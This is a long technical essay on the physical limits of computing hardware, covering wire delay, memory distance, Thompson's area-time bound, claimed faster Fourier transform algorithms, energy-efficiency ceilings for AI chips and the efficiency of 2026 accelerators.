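*A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling and Management* (2025) notes that chips with many cores still have to idle some of them or slow them down to stay within their power and heat limits. Idle transistors leak current, so switching a block off fully means cutting its power supply. Ho and colleagues calculate that if each of the H100's transistors leaked 10 nanoamps, a commonly reported figure, the total leakage would be 520 watts, though real chips evidently leak much less.

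Even at full power, most of an H100's transistors don't switch on any given clock tick. If all 80 billion switched on every tick, at 10^-16 joules each, the chip would draw about 15,000 watts. It draws 700 watts, enough to switch fewer than 5% of them per tick, even before counting the energy used in long wires. This differs from dark silicon, since most gates in a working circuit don't change value on a given tick, and memory cells store data without switching. Because so few transistors switch at once, a chip's computing power can't be estimated by multiplying its transistor count by its clock rate.

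## How do distance and chip area limit speed?

Signals cross a chip at about a hundredth of the speed of light, so large chips and memories spend much of their time waiting for bits to arrive. Chip area also limits speed because only so many wires fit side by side, which limits how many bits can pass from one half of the chip to the other in each clock tick. Neither faster transistors nor algorithms with fewer arithmetic steps remove these limits.

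### Why a wire is slower than light

Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond, or about 16 cm in one tick of a 1.83 GHz clock, which is roughly the H100's clock rate. The insulator around a wire slows the signal. Silicon dioxide halves the signal's speed to 8 cm per tick, which is still more than enough to cross a chip.

The thin wires on a chip are much slower than this, because charge has to flow through their resistance to fill their capacitance. Both grow with length, so a wire twice as long takes about four times as long to fill. If each millimetre has resistance r and capacitance c, a wire of length L has a delay of about

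½ × r × c × L².

The factor of a half is there because charge that stops near the start of the wire passes through little of the resistance. With 0.2 picofarads and 1,000 ohms per millimetre, a 1 mm wire takes 0.1 nanoseconds. A 10 mm wire takes 10 nanoseconds, or 18 ticks. Light would travel 3 metres in that time.

Repeaters reduce the delay by dividing a long wire into short pieces. Suppose each repeater adds a delay of 0.02 nanoseconds. Ten pieces of 1 mm then take 10 × (0.1 + 0.02) = 1.2 nanoseconds. The fastest arrangement has 22 pieces and takes 0.9 nanoseconds. With 100 pieces the delay is 2.1 nanoseconds, nearly all of it in the repeaters. The best piece length doesn't depend on the length of the wire, so a 20 mm wire needs 44 pieces and takes 1.8 nanoseconds. With repeaters, the delay grows in proportion to the distance instead of its square.

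Repeaters use energy, though. Dividing the wire into 10 pieces instead of 22 makes the signal a third slower but removes more than half of the repeaters, which is often a worthwhile tradeoff. Markov reports that wires and repeaters together use 30 to 60% of a conventional chip's energy.

In *On the Model of Computation*, Dally and Vishkin (2022) debated whether programmers should take such delays into account. Dally gives a delay of 0.4 nanoseconds per millimetre for on-chip wires. A signal would then take 16 nanoseconds to travel 40 mm along the edges of a 400 mm² chip, from one corner to the opposite one. That is 29 ticks at 1.83 GHz, and 120 times as long as light would take. The estimate of 0.9 nanoseconds for 10 mm is less than a quarter of the delay Dally's figure implies, probably because it ignores the repeaters' own resistance and assumes they are spaced purely for speed. Between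 chips, where conductors are much thicker, Dally gives 6 nanoseconds per metre, which is about half the speed of light.

Shrinking a chip's features makes its long wires slower. If a wire becomes 30% narrower and 30% thinner, its cross-section halves and its resistance per millimetre doubles, while its capacitance per millimetre stays the same. A short wire between neighbouring gates also gets 30% shorter, which keeps its delay about the same. A wire that crosses the whole chip stays the same length, so without repeaters its delay doubles. According to Markov, gates caused most of the delay in circuits until about 2000, and wires have caused most of it since.

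### Memory gets slower as it gets bigger

Computer scientists usually count an algorithm's steps on an imaginary random-access machine, which can read any memory cell in one step, however large the memory. A real memory can't work this way, because adding cells puts some of them farther away. If N cells are laid out in a flat square, the distance to the farthest one grows as √N, and if they are packed into a solid cube, it grows as the cube root of N. Doubling the distance takes four times as many cells in the square and eight times as many in the cube.

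In Dally's example, on-chip memory is made of 8-kilobyte blocks. Reading 64 bits from one block takes 0.3 nanoseconds. Reading them from a 256-megabyte memory made of such blocks takes 12.3 nanoseconds, including 12 for signals to travel 15 mm each way. By the square-root rule, one gigabyte of the same memory would need 24 nanoseconds of travel.

A typical desktop computer combines several kinds of memory, with roughly the delays below. The memory in each row has about 1,000 times the capacity of the one above.

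| Memory | Capacity | Delay | Increase in delay | √N predicts | Cube root of N predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest cache | 32 KB | 1 ns | – | – | – |
| Largest cache | 32 MB | 10 ns | 10 times | 32 times | 10 times |
| Main memory | 32 GB | 80 ns | 8 times | 32 times | 10 times |

The cube root fits better, but partly by coincidence, since the memory cells are not in a solid block. The smallest cache has fixed delays that have little to do with distance, and main memory uses denser cells than the caches do. A round trip across ten centimetres of circuit board takes just over one of main memory's 80 nanoseconds, and the memory chips and their control circuits account for most of the rest.

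A program can hide these delays by requesting many cells at once, as GPUs do, but only if the addresses of those cells are available in advance. If each cell contains the address of the next one, the program has to wait for each read to finish before it can start another. Following N such links in random order through a flat memory takes time proportional to N × √N, although the standard count gives N steps.

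### Should algorithm analysis include distance?

Dally proposes that each arithmetic operation should still count as one unit, but that each memory access should count in proportion to distance. In one example, 16 chips, each with 256 cores, add up a table stored in their on-chip memories. If every core adds the numbers stored next to it and passes on its total, reading 64 bits takes 1.9 picojoules. If the numbers are assigned to cores at random, the average read takes about 680 picojoules, some 350 times as much, although both programs are equally good under the standard models.

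Accounting for distance can also change which algorithm is best. Training a neural network uses each layer's intermediate values twice, so they must be either stored or recomputed. Storing a 16-bit value outside the chip and fetching it back takes 640 picojoules. Recomputing it in a layer of n values takes n multiply-and-add steps at 0.16 picojoules each, so recomputing saves energy when n is below 640/0.16 = 4,000. For a layer of 256 values, recomputing takes about a sixteenth of the energy, even though it takes more steps.

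The earlier essay *New Computer Architectures* also argued that the usual models emphasise the wrong details, since wires require more resources than gates and the models ignore the resources programs need to create and destroy data.

Vishkin accepts Dally's method for specialised routines and accelerators, but not as the general model. Vishkin thinks the greater problem is that parallel computers are too hard to program, and that having to consider where every number is stored would make this worse. Vishkin prefers a model in which any number of operations can happen in one step, all with equal access to a shared memory, and would leave the placement of data to compilers and hardware. Vishkin's group built a prototype based on this approach, which nearly a thousand students at one high school have programmed. It was competitive with commercial processors and GPUs of its time, mainly on problems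 with irregular memory access.

This may be a good reason to hide distance from programmers, but it doesn't contradict Dally's figures. A compiler can put data near the circuits that use it, but the space there holds a limited number of cells, so estimates of a machine's speed still have to include distance.

### Cutting the chip in half

In 1979, the computer scientist Clark Thompson derived a limit from the number of wires that can fit across the middle of a chip. This limit would hold even if signals crossed the chip instantly.

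1. Cut a chip of area A in two across its narrower dimension, so that half of the input numbers enter on each side. The cut is at most about √A long.
2. If neighbouring wires are a distance w apart, at most √A/w of them cross the cut in one layer. Each carries one bit per tick, so at most T × √A/w bits cross in T ticks.
3. Suppose that the task requires I bits to cross. Then T × √A/w must be at least I. Squaring both sides gives

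A × T² ≥ (I × w)².

Once a chip is at this limit, halving its time takes four times the area. The argument assumes that each input enters the chip once, at one place. Extra layers of wiring relax the limit by a fixed factor but don't change how it grows with the size of the task.

For some tasks I is tiny. To add up n numbers, each half of the chip can add its own numbers, and then only a single total has to cross. The Fourier transform needs far more communication. It turns n samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of n frequencies. Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, and the weights are complex numbers of size 1.

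One side of the cut must produce at least n/2 of the outputs, and the other side receives n/2 of the inputs. The block of weights connecting them has at least n²/4 entries, so the squares of their sizes add up to at least n²/4. Each independent combination of inputs sent across the cut can account for at most n of this total, because the transform multiplies the length of an input vector by exactly √n, and no block of it can multiply a vector's length by more. At least (n²/4)/n = n/4 independent numbers must therefore cross. If each has b bits, I is roughly nb/4.

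A transform of about a million samples (2^20) at 32 bits each must send about 8.4 million bits across the cut. On a chip 26 mm wide, the width of a full exposure, one layer has room for 260,000 wires spaced 100 nm apart, so the transfer takes at least 32 ticks. Finishing in 16 ticks would require a chip 52 mm wide or twice as many wiring layers. Doubling the number of samples roughly doubles the arithmetic but quadruples the minimum of A × T².

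Multiplying two n-bit numbers has a similar limit, with I proportional to n. Multiplying by 2^k shifts every bit by k places, and for any arrangement of the inputs and outputs, some shift sends a fixed share of the bits across the chip.

### What if the arithmetic takes fewer steps?

The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log n operations by reusing intermediate sums. In autumn 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that take fewer. *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (Yao and Liu, 2026) builds on this work and proves that n(log n)^(1−δ) operations are enough, up to a constant factor, with δ = 0.00302.

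*Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) describes the October advance as faster in a "VERY theoretical sense". For a million samples, (log n)^0.00302 is about 1.008, so the saving would be 0.8% if the constant factors were equal. Halving the number of operations would take a list whose length has about 2 × 10^99 digits. The constant factor is also probably enormous, because the construction multiplies a basic building block by itself 11,640 times.

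OpenAI's next result, in November, was much stronger. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the minimum circuit size for the Fourier transform is n√(log n), apart from arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm. The lower bound relies on a property of small circuits that Kasanmascheff describes in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. The weights of a small circuit always split into a part with few connections and a part built from few independent combinations of the inputs, but the Fourier transform's weights don't. It is still unknown whether a circuit can reach n√(log n) to within a constant factor.

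None of these algorithms reduces the number of bits that must cross the cut. The figure of n/4 numbers comes from the transform's weights, so it is the same for every method of computing the transform. A designer could use the saving to fit the arithmetic into a smaller chip, but a smaller chip has room for fewer wires across its middle.

On present hardware there is an even larger obstacle. Yao and Liu cite an earlier FFT that takes about 15/4 × n × log₂ n ordinary operations, or 79 million for the example. The H100 does at most about 540,000 16-bit operations per tick. The H200 has the same processor, and its memory delivers about 4.5 × 10^12 bytes a second.

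| Part of a million-sample transform | Ticks at 1.83 GHz |
|---|---|
| Sending the minimum number of bits across the cut | at least 32 |
| Arithmetic at the peak rate | about 146 |
| Reading the inputs from memory and writing back the results | about 3,400 |

If the November algorithm's constant factor were as small as the earlier FFT's, which nobody has shown, the arithmetic would fall to about 33 ticks, but the memory traffic would still take 3,400. Fu, Kumbong and colleagues (2023) found in *FlashFFTConv* that FFTs use GPUs poorly. By reorganising the work to suit the GPU's matrix units, they sped up FFT-based calculations on long sequences by up to 7.9 times, a far larger practical gain than any the 2026 algorithms have yet produced.

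### What each result counts

There is no contradiction between the new algorithms and Thompson's limit, because they measure different things.

| Result | What it counts | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's limit | chip area, ticks, bits crossing a cut | arithmetic within each half |
| Yao and Liu's algorithm | exact operations on complex numbers, and memory accesses | distance, rounding |
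| OpenAI's November result | gates, each forming a weighted sum of two values | length of wires, rounding |

Yao and Liu's machine stores each complex number exactly, whereas a real chip has to round. The machine may also multiply by constants of any size, and an older result shows why that matters. *An Omega((n log n)/R) Lower Bound for Fourier Transform Computation* (2014) describes Morgenstern's proof that the Fourier transform takes at least ½ n log₂ n steps if no constant is larger than 1. Morgenstern tracked the largest determinant of any square block of the weights computed so far, which at most doubles with each step. The determinant of the complete transform is n^(n/2), and reaching that by doubling takes ½ n log₂ n steps.

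Any method that takes fewer steps for long lists must therefore use large constants. Those constants might be harmless, since dividing every output by √n brings the determinant down to 1, and Morgenstern's argument then gives no useful minimum. The 2014 paper replaces the cap on constants with a cap, R, on how much the calculation may magnify errors, and derives a minimum of order (n log n)/R. Under its assumptions, a calculation can save many steps only by losing some precision. Restoring that precision takes more bits per number, so more bits must cross the chip.

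OpenAI's October release also included an algorithm that multiplies two n-bit numbers in slightly fewer than n log n bit operations. Harvey and van der Hoeven set the previous record of n log n in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* by reducing multiplication to a set of Fourier transforms. Harvey writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026) that experts widely believed this record was the best possible.

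The new count holds for Boolean circuits, where wires add nothing to the count, and for multitape Turing machines, which move along their memory tapes one cell at a time. A Turing machine takes longer to reach more distant data, but it works so slowly that Thompson's limit hardly affects it. Its area is proportional to n and its time is about n log n, so its A × T² is about n³(log n)². The limit for multiplication is proportional to n², so the machine would remain far above it even if its time were slightly shorter.

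### Very large machines

More processors help only if signals can travel between them in time. Fisher derived a limit from this in 1988, which Markov gives as an example of a reasonably tight limit. In t ticks, a signal can reach only the processors within a distance proportional to t. A flat grid has about t² processors within that distance, and each can do at most t steps, so at most about t³ steps can contribute to the answer. A calculation that takes S steps on one processor therefore needs at least about the cube root of S ticks on a flat grid, or the fourth root in a solid one. For a trillion steps, that is about 10,000 ticks on the flat grid and 1,000 in the solid one. By contrast, in abstract models that ignore distance, enough processors can finish an FFT or a matrix multiplication in about log n steps, where n is the input size.

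Delay becomes severe in the planet-sized computers that people sometimes imagine for the far future.

| Width of machine | Time for light to cross | Ticks at 1.83 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Chip, 28 mm | 0.09 ns | 0.2 |
| Large building, 300 m | 1 microsecond | 1,800 |
| Earth, 12,700 km | 42 milliseconds | 78 million |
| Jupiter, 143,000 km | 0.48 seconds | 870 million |

Suppose a machine gathers data from all its parts at the centre, computes something and sends the result back out. The signals alone take as long as light takes to cross the machine. A machine that has to do this within a millisecond can be at most 300 km wide, and one the size of Jupiter would need about half a second each time. Training clusters have the same problem, but it is much milder because they are only the size of a building.

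Connections also become scarce as a machine grows, as they do in a thick stack of chips. In a solid machine ten times as wide, each processor gets a tenth as much communication capacity between the machine's two halves. Packing the processors more tightly would shorten the distances but make cooling harder.

A Jupiter-sized computer would therefore have to work as many loosely coupled computers, each running for millions of ticks on its own data and exchanging fairly short results. It could test vast numbers of separate designs or search many branches of a problem at once. A long chain of steps that each depend on the one before would run fastest in a region a few centimetres wide, and the rest of the computer could do little to speed it up.

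## How much more efficient can chips become?

The most detailed published estimate implies that digital chips could eventually do about 300 times as many 4-bit operations per joule as the best AI chips of 2026. That figure is uncertain by a factor of five either way, and reaching it would take much smaller transistors than the industry plans to make. Estimates that chips could become millions of times more efficient come from applying the Landauer limit to the few bits that a multiplication has to lose, but ordinary circuits can't come close to using that little energy.

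### A model of transistors and wires

Ho and colleagues built their 2023 model for CMOS chips doing 4-bit arithmetic. It adds the energy lost in transistors to the energy lost in wires:

energy per operation = (Q × n) + (c × L × w × V²)

They gave each quantity a range that they thought an extremely efficient chip might reach.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | published minimums for reliable irreversible switches |
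| n, switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | a 4-bit multiplier, with and without overhead |
| c, wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F | a tenth of today's value, up to today's |
| L, average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | five times the spacing of transistor gates |
| w, wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | one wire per switch |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | theory at the low end, the industry roadmap at the high end |

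The switch count is based on a published multiplier with 16 AND gates and 12 small adders, which needs 368 transistors. The estimate uses 300 to allow for better design. Typically, about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch on each clock tick, which gives the minimum of 30. The maximum of 3,000 assumes that control and other overhead increase the number of transistors tenfold and that nearly all of them switch.

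They inferred a wire length of about 240 nm per switching transistor from the H100's power consumption. That is five times the 48 nm gate spacing of the newest processes, and they assumed this ratio would stay the same as transistors shrink.

They then drew random values from these ranges many times, sampling uniformly on a logarithmic scale. Because nobody knows how the quantities depend on one another, they also varied how strongly the quantities were correlated, which widened the spread. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J at FP4, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five.

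The H100 does about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J at FP16. A simple multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of bits, so Ho and colleagues divided their FP4 figure by 16 to get 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J at FP16. This is 207 times the H100's efficiency, and they estimated a 50% chance that progress will stop before that point. In a summary of their paper, they calculated that a chip this efficient, given as much energy as the world used in 2021, could do about 10^35 operations in a year, roughly ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4.

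### Do the paper's slips matter?

The paper gives kT ln 2 at room temperature as 4 × 10^-21 joules, but that is the value of kT. The correct value of kT ln 2 is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The error doesn't affect the result, because the range for Q comes from other papers' estimates.

The printed limits for the wires are also wrong. The least favourable values in the table give

2 × 10^-10 × 190 × 10^-9 × 3,000 × 0.6² = 4.1 × 10^-14 joules,

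or 2.4 × 10^13 FLOP/J. The most favourable give 1.3 × 10^19. The paper prints 1.5 × 10^13 and 1.3 × 10^18, which are the results of multiplying by V instead of V².

The random sampling evidently didn't contain the same mistake, which would have changed the main result. With V unsquared and every quantity at the middle of its logarithmic range, the model gives 3.6 × 10^15 FLOP/J. Random sampling can only push the geometric mean below this midpoint figure, because the larger of the two energy terms dominates the sum. The published mean is higher, at 4.7 × 10^15, so the sampling must have used V². With V squared, the midpoint figure is 9.3 × 10^15, which is consistent with the published mean.

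### How realistic is the central estimate?

The assumptions matter more than the slips, and several are optimistic. The lowest value of Q is about 7 kT, at which thermal noise would flip a switch about once in 1,400 chances. At the middle value, 42 kT, the earlier example chip would make several thermal errors a second. It needed 61 kT to keep to one a year. A neural network might tolerate such errors in its arithmetic, but the control circuits would need stronger signals.

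The voltages are also low. On a logarithmic scale, nearly 40% of the range lies below 0.2 volts, where Zhai and colleagues found that leakage cancels the savings from lower voltage. Ho and colleagues left leakage out because a chip with as many recent transistors as the H100 has would leak only about 0.01 watts. But leakage matters more at very low voltages, where chips run slowly. Setting V to a more practical 0.5 volts in the wire term lowers the midpoint figure from 9.3 × 10^15 to 3.5 × 10^15, a change well within the stated uncertainty.

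*Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally 2023) describes a small 4-bit test chip that NVIDIA made on a 5 nm process. At 0.46 volts, it did 95.6 trillion operations per joule, or about 10 femtojoules (fJ) each, on data in which half the inputs were zero. A 5 nm transistor that uses 0.1 fJ per switch at 0.7 volts would use about 0.043 fJ at 0.46 volts, so 300 switches would take 13 fJ. The model's middle value of 300 switches per operation therefore looks about right, but its energy per switch is harder to justify.

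The central estimate is still 49 times the test chip's efficiency. Lowering the voltage to 0.2 volts would raise efficiency by a factor of about 5, so the remaining factor of 9 would have to come mainly from lower capacitance. To cut capacitance ninefold, a transistor with the same proportions would need to be nine times smaller in every dimension. In the roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, gate spacing is projected to fall only from 48 to 38 nm by 2037.

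With that modest shrinkage and no change in voltage, the test chip would reach about 1.2 × 10^14 operations per joule, roughly 8 times the FP4 efficiency of NVIDIA's Rubin. At 0.2 volts, with the same shrinkage, it would reach about 6 × 10^14, or roughly 40 times Rubin's efficiency. This rough calculation suggests that known methods could plausibly make chips tens of times more efficient, but that making them hundreds of times more efficient would require a much better switch.

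Even the smaller gains would require much more chip area. The test chip's slowest clock speed is 152 MHz, presumably at its lowest voltage. At that speed, the design would need about eleven times Rubin's chip area to do as many operations per second.

The model also leaves out most data movement, because it includes only the wires inside the arithmetic unit. If reading external memory still took 5 picojoules per bit, fetching a 4-bit weight would take 20 picojoules. Rubin has to use a weight about 150 times before the arithmetic takes as much energy as the fetch, and a chip at the model's central estimate would have to use it about 47,000 times. Unless memory access also took much less energy, most AI programs would get only a small part of the benefit from more efficient arithmetic.

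### How far away is the Landauer limit?

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which Forethought calls a rough research note, gives a much higher ceiling. At room temperature, the Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. An 8-bit operation takes two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it erases 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. It estimates that chips today reach about 10^13 FLOP/J, which leaves room for improvement by a factor of about 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

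The note doesn't give the precision of the 10^13 figure. The best NVIDIA chips of early 2025, the Blackwell generation, did about 4 to 5 × 10^12 FLOP/J at FP8 on dense data (with no zeros skipped). They reached 10^13 only at FP4, or at FP8 if skipped operations on zeros were counted. A dense 8-bit comparison raises the gap only slightly, to 6.8 or 6.9 orders of magnitude.

The ceiling itself has a bigger problem. It counts only the bits that a multiplication has to lose, but a CMOS multiplier dissipates energy whenever a transistor switches. By the scaling that Ho and colleagues use, an 8-bit multiplier has about 1,200 transistors. If a tenth of them switch, each multiplication takes 120 switches. At the 61 kT (2.5 × 10^-19 joules) that a reliable switch needs, all of which CMOS loses, that comes to

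120 × 2.5 × 10^-19 = 3 × 10^-17 joules, or 3.3 × 10^16 FLOP/J.

This is about 900 times lower than Forethought's ceiling, and it still ignores wires and control circuits.

| Assumptions for an 8-bit operation | FLOP/J | Multiple of Rubin's FP8 efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits erased at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10^19 | 4 million |
| 10 switches at 61 kT | 4 × 10^17 | 50,000 |
| 120 switches at 61 kT | 3.3 × 10^16 | 4,300 |
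| 1,200 switches at 61 kT | 3.3 × 10^15 | 430 |
| Central estimate of Ho and colleagues, including wires | 1.2 × 10^15 | 150 |

An efficiency of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J is physically possible, but a multiplier that loses only ten bits must carry out nearly all its intermediate steps without losing information. Forethought presents the figure as a limit for non-reversible computing, yet only a mostly reversible machine could reach it, and a fully reversible one could exceed it.

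The note also estimates that better software could increase AI's computing resources by about 12 orders of magnitude, and that making more chips could add about 5 using energy captured on Earth and another 9 using all the Sun's output. Software and chip technology, which could add about 6, give a total of about 18. Making more chips raises that to about 23 with energy captured on Earth, and to about 32 with the Sun's full output. If chip technology could add only the 2 orders of magnitude that Forethought allows for the current paradigm, based on Ho and colleagues' estimate, each total would fall by 4.

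The software estimate is the largest of these and depends on several guesses. It starts from an assumed 10^29 FLOP to train a future GPT-6 and 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning, a gap of 5 orders of magnitude. It then adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for better data and better algorithms than the brain's.

### The chips of 2026

A chip's peak efficiency is its peak rate divided by its rated power. The table uses dense rates. The figures for Maia 200, TPU v7 and Trainium 3 come from a Microsoft comparison reproduced in heise's *Microsoft Azure*. The power ratings in that comparison are estimates. Microsoft's *Maia 200* (2026) lists 750 watts for the chip instead of 880, so the Maia 200 row shows a range.

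| Chip | Power (W) | FP16 (10^12 FLOP/J) | FP8 (10^12 FLOP/J) | FP4 (10^12 FLOP/J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 700 | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
| NVIDIA GB200 (Blackwell) | 1,000–1,400 | 1.8–2.5 | 3.6–5.0 | 7–10 |
| Google TPU v7 | 1,000 | 2.3 | 4.6 | – |
| Amazon Trainium 3 | 700 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 750–880 | 1.4–1.7 | 5.8–6.8 | 11.5–13.5 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2,300 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 |

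Rubin is the most efficient of these at FP4 and FP8, but not at FP16. Its FP4 efficiency is about 1/300 of the central estimate from Ho and colleagues' model. At FP16 the fraction is larger, about 1/170, because going from 16 bits to 4 makes Rubin only nine times faster, compared with the 16-fold gain assumed in the model.

Manufacturers don't always aim for the highest FLOP/J. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin* that customers can run Rubin at 1,800 watts instead of the full 2,300, and that NVIDIA considers the lower setting the most efficient. The higher setting raises a whole rack's power by 20% but its performance by much less. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, NVIDIA raised the rating from 1,800 watts to compete with AMD. Buyers also had good reason to use more power for more speed in 2023, when five years of electricity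 for an H100 cost about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price, by Ho and colleagues' figures.

AMD's competing chip, the MI455X, came out in July 2026. AMD lists 40.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s at FP4 but no power rating in its main specifications. The chip would match Rubin's efficiency if it drew about 2,650 watts.

Claims about chip efficiency often leave out the numerical precision. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) says that Rubin is not strictly more efficient than Blackwell because its power rose so much. That holds at FP16, but at FP4 Rubin is 1.5 to 2.1 times as efficient. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the CMOS energy floor at about 100 fJ per operation and cites Ho and colleagues, whose central estimate of the floor is 0.2 fJ at FP4 and 3.4 fJ at FP16. Rubin already uses 66 fJ per operation at FP4, so 100 fJ can't be a floor for CMOS in general.

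All these figures are peaks. For the efficiency chips sustain in practice, *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10^12 FLOP/J for 2026, about a fifteenth of Rubin's FP4 peak.

### How much of the gain came from lower precision?

*Trends in machine learning hardware*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that the efficiency of AI GPUs doubled every three years. Epoch AI's later *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading chips doubled every two years, and its *AI energy use* page still gave a rate of about 40% a year in 2026.

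Growth of 40% a year multiplies efficiency by 2.7 in three years. Rubin's efficiency at FP8 is 2.7 times the H100's, which fits the trend. At FP16 it is only 1.2 times the H100's, and the best FP16 figure in the table is at most 1.8 times the H100's.

Moving from an H100 at FP16 to Rubin at FP4 gives about eleven times as many operations per joule. Lower precision accounts for a factor of nearly 9, and everything else for a factor of 1.2. Starting from an H100 at FP8 instead, the gain is a factor of 5.4, of which lower precision accounts for a factor of 2.

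The 2.7-fold gain at FP8 also comes partly from NVIDIA's focus on low-precision number formats. Chu and colleagues report that Rubin's matrix units are twice as wide as Blackwell's at FP4 and FP8 but no wider at FP16. NVIDIA used much of the new circuitry to speed up the formats it expects most AI programs to use.

Low precision has been the largest source of speed for longer than that. In a June 2026 talk, Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, said that the performance of a single NVIDIA GPU had risen 5,000-fold in 12 years. Together with a figure from Dally's 2023 slides for complex instructions, the gains break down as follows:

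| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Smaller number formats, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 |
| Instructions that do many operations at once | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing processes | 3 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 |
| Two dies sold as one GPU | 2 |

These are gains in speed, and not all of them save energy. Using two dies also doubles the power. The factor for skipping zeros applies only if a program's data fits a fixed pattern of at least two zeros in every four numbers. Chu and colleagues write that programmers mostly ignored this feature. Rubin has a more flexible version, but many engineers doubt that it will work well.

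The second-largest gain is nearly used up. Dally puts the overhead of fetching and decoding instructions at about 11% now, so eliminating it would save at most a tenth of the energy.

NVIDIA went from 32 bits to 4 with only a small loss of accuracy by using the 16 values that 4 bits can represent more carefully. If most weights in a network lie between −0.2 and 0.2 but a few reach 0.8, spreading the values evenly from −0.8 to 0.8 wastes most of them. Treating the outliers as if they were ±0.2 makes the spacing four times finer for the rest. Dally says that with the best cut-off, 4 bits are almost as accurate as 6. The chip also scales each group of 16 numbers separately, which adds half a bit per number for the scale factor and improves accuracy by about one more bit.

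A chip can also store the logarithm of each number, so that multiplying two numbers only requires adding their logarithms. The largest rounding error for 4-bit numbers is then 9%, compared with 13% for the floating-point format. Adding logarithmic numbers is harder, but a chip can sum thousands of products and convert the result once at the end.

The Next Platform reported some years ago that Dally did not expect precision to fall much below 4 bits, because accuracy would suffer. In 2026, he thought chips could go "quite a bit less than four bits", though with more difficulty than before. A 2-bit multiplier would use about a quarter of the energy of a 4-bit one. The physical limit on efficiency would also be higher for 2-bit operations, so this gain wouldn't bring chips any closer to the limit for a given precision.

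Manufacturing improvements alone would take a long time to bring chips near the limit. According to SemiAnalysis, TSMC's 2 nm process uses 30% less power than the previous one at the same speed, which makes it 1.4 times as efficient. A 300-fold gain would take 16 such steps. If all sources of improvement together raised efficiency by 40% a year at equal precision, chips would reach the model's central estimate in about 17 years, or 12 to 22 years for its one-standard-deviation range. Slow progress at FP16 since 2023 is a reason to expect this to take longer.

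### What lies outside the model

Ho and colleagues limited their estimate to digital chips that store information as electric charge, lose most of their signal energy and keep memory separate from logic. They also excluded specially engineered materials such as carbon nanotube wires. Hardware outside this scope, such as reversible chips, optical links and computing inside memory, could exceed their estimate, but each alternative has drawbacks.

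Analog chips, which are also outside the model, save energy by reducing the number of switches. They represent a number by the size of a voltage or current, so a single component can do a multiplication that takes a digital circuit hundreds of transistors. The difficulty is noise. The random voltage on a capacitor of capacitance C is typically √(kT/C). If neighbouring values must be six times this far apart, holding one of 2^b values requires an energy of about

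C × V² = 36 × 4^b × kT.

At 4 bits, the analog energy is 4 × 10^-17 joules, about a fifth of the energy of a digital operation at the central estimate. At 8 bits it is 10^-14 joules, more than ten times the digital figure, because each extra bit quadruples the analog energy while a digital multiplier grows only with the square of the number of bits. Analog circuits can spread this energy over many multiplications by adding up the results before reading the total, but they also need converters to exchange data with digital circuits. Analog circuits are therefore most promising at low precision, which AI programs increasingly use.

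*Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) argues for chips that use effects such as noise to compute, as thermodynamic computers do. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) allows for any new technology, including analog and brain-inspired designs, that lowers the energy per operation without slowing the whole computation. This condition would rule out a reversible or low-voltage chip that saved energy only by running slowly, unless its owner could afford enough extra chips to make up for the lost speed.

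Dally does not consider non-silicon computing competitive yet. Digital chips are still improving, so a new kind of hardware has to be more efficient than those on sale when it is ready, at the same precision and counting the energy used by its memory and converters. At 4 bits, it would have to beat Rubin's 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/J today, and NVIDIA's digital test chip had already reached more than six times that efficiency by 2023.

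## How far do data movement and delay limit training and running AI models?

When a language model writes for a single user, a chip's arithmetic circuits can be idle more than 99% of the time while they wait for the model's weights to arrive from memory. Training keeps chips much busier, but a large enough run has to split its work so finely across them that moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. For a three-month run on H100s, this would begin at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, 40 times the largest known run. Delay separately limits any sequence of steps in which each depends on the one before, such as training updates or the words in a single line of thought.

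### When does a chip wait for its memory?

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory. The roofline model uses it to predict how fast the program can run:

rate = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

On a graph of rate against intensity, this appears as a line that rises and then levels off where the intensity equals the peak rate divided by the bandwidth. For NVIDIA's A100 at 16 bits, *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) gives a peak rate of 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s and a bandwidth of 2.04 × 10^12 bytes a second, so the line levels off at 153 FLOP per byte. For the H100 at 8 bits, it levels off at about 600 FLOP per byte.

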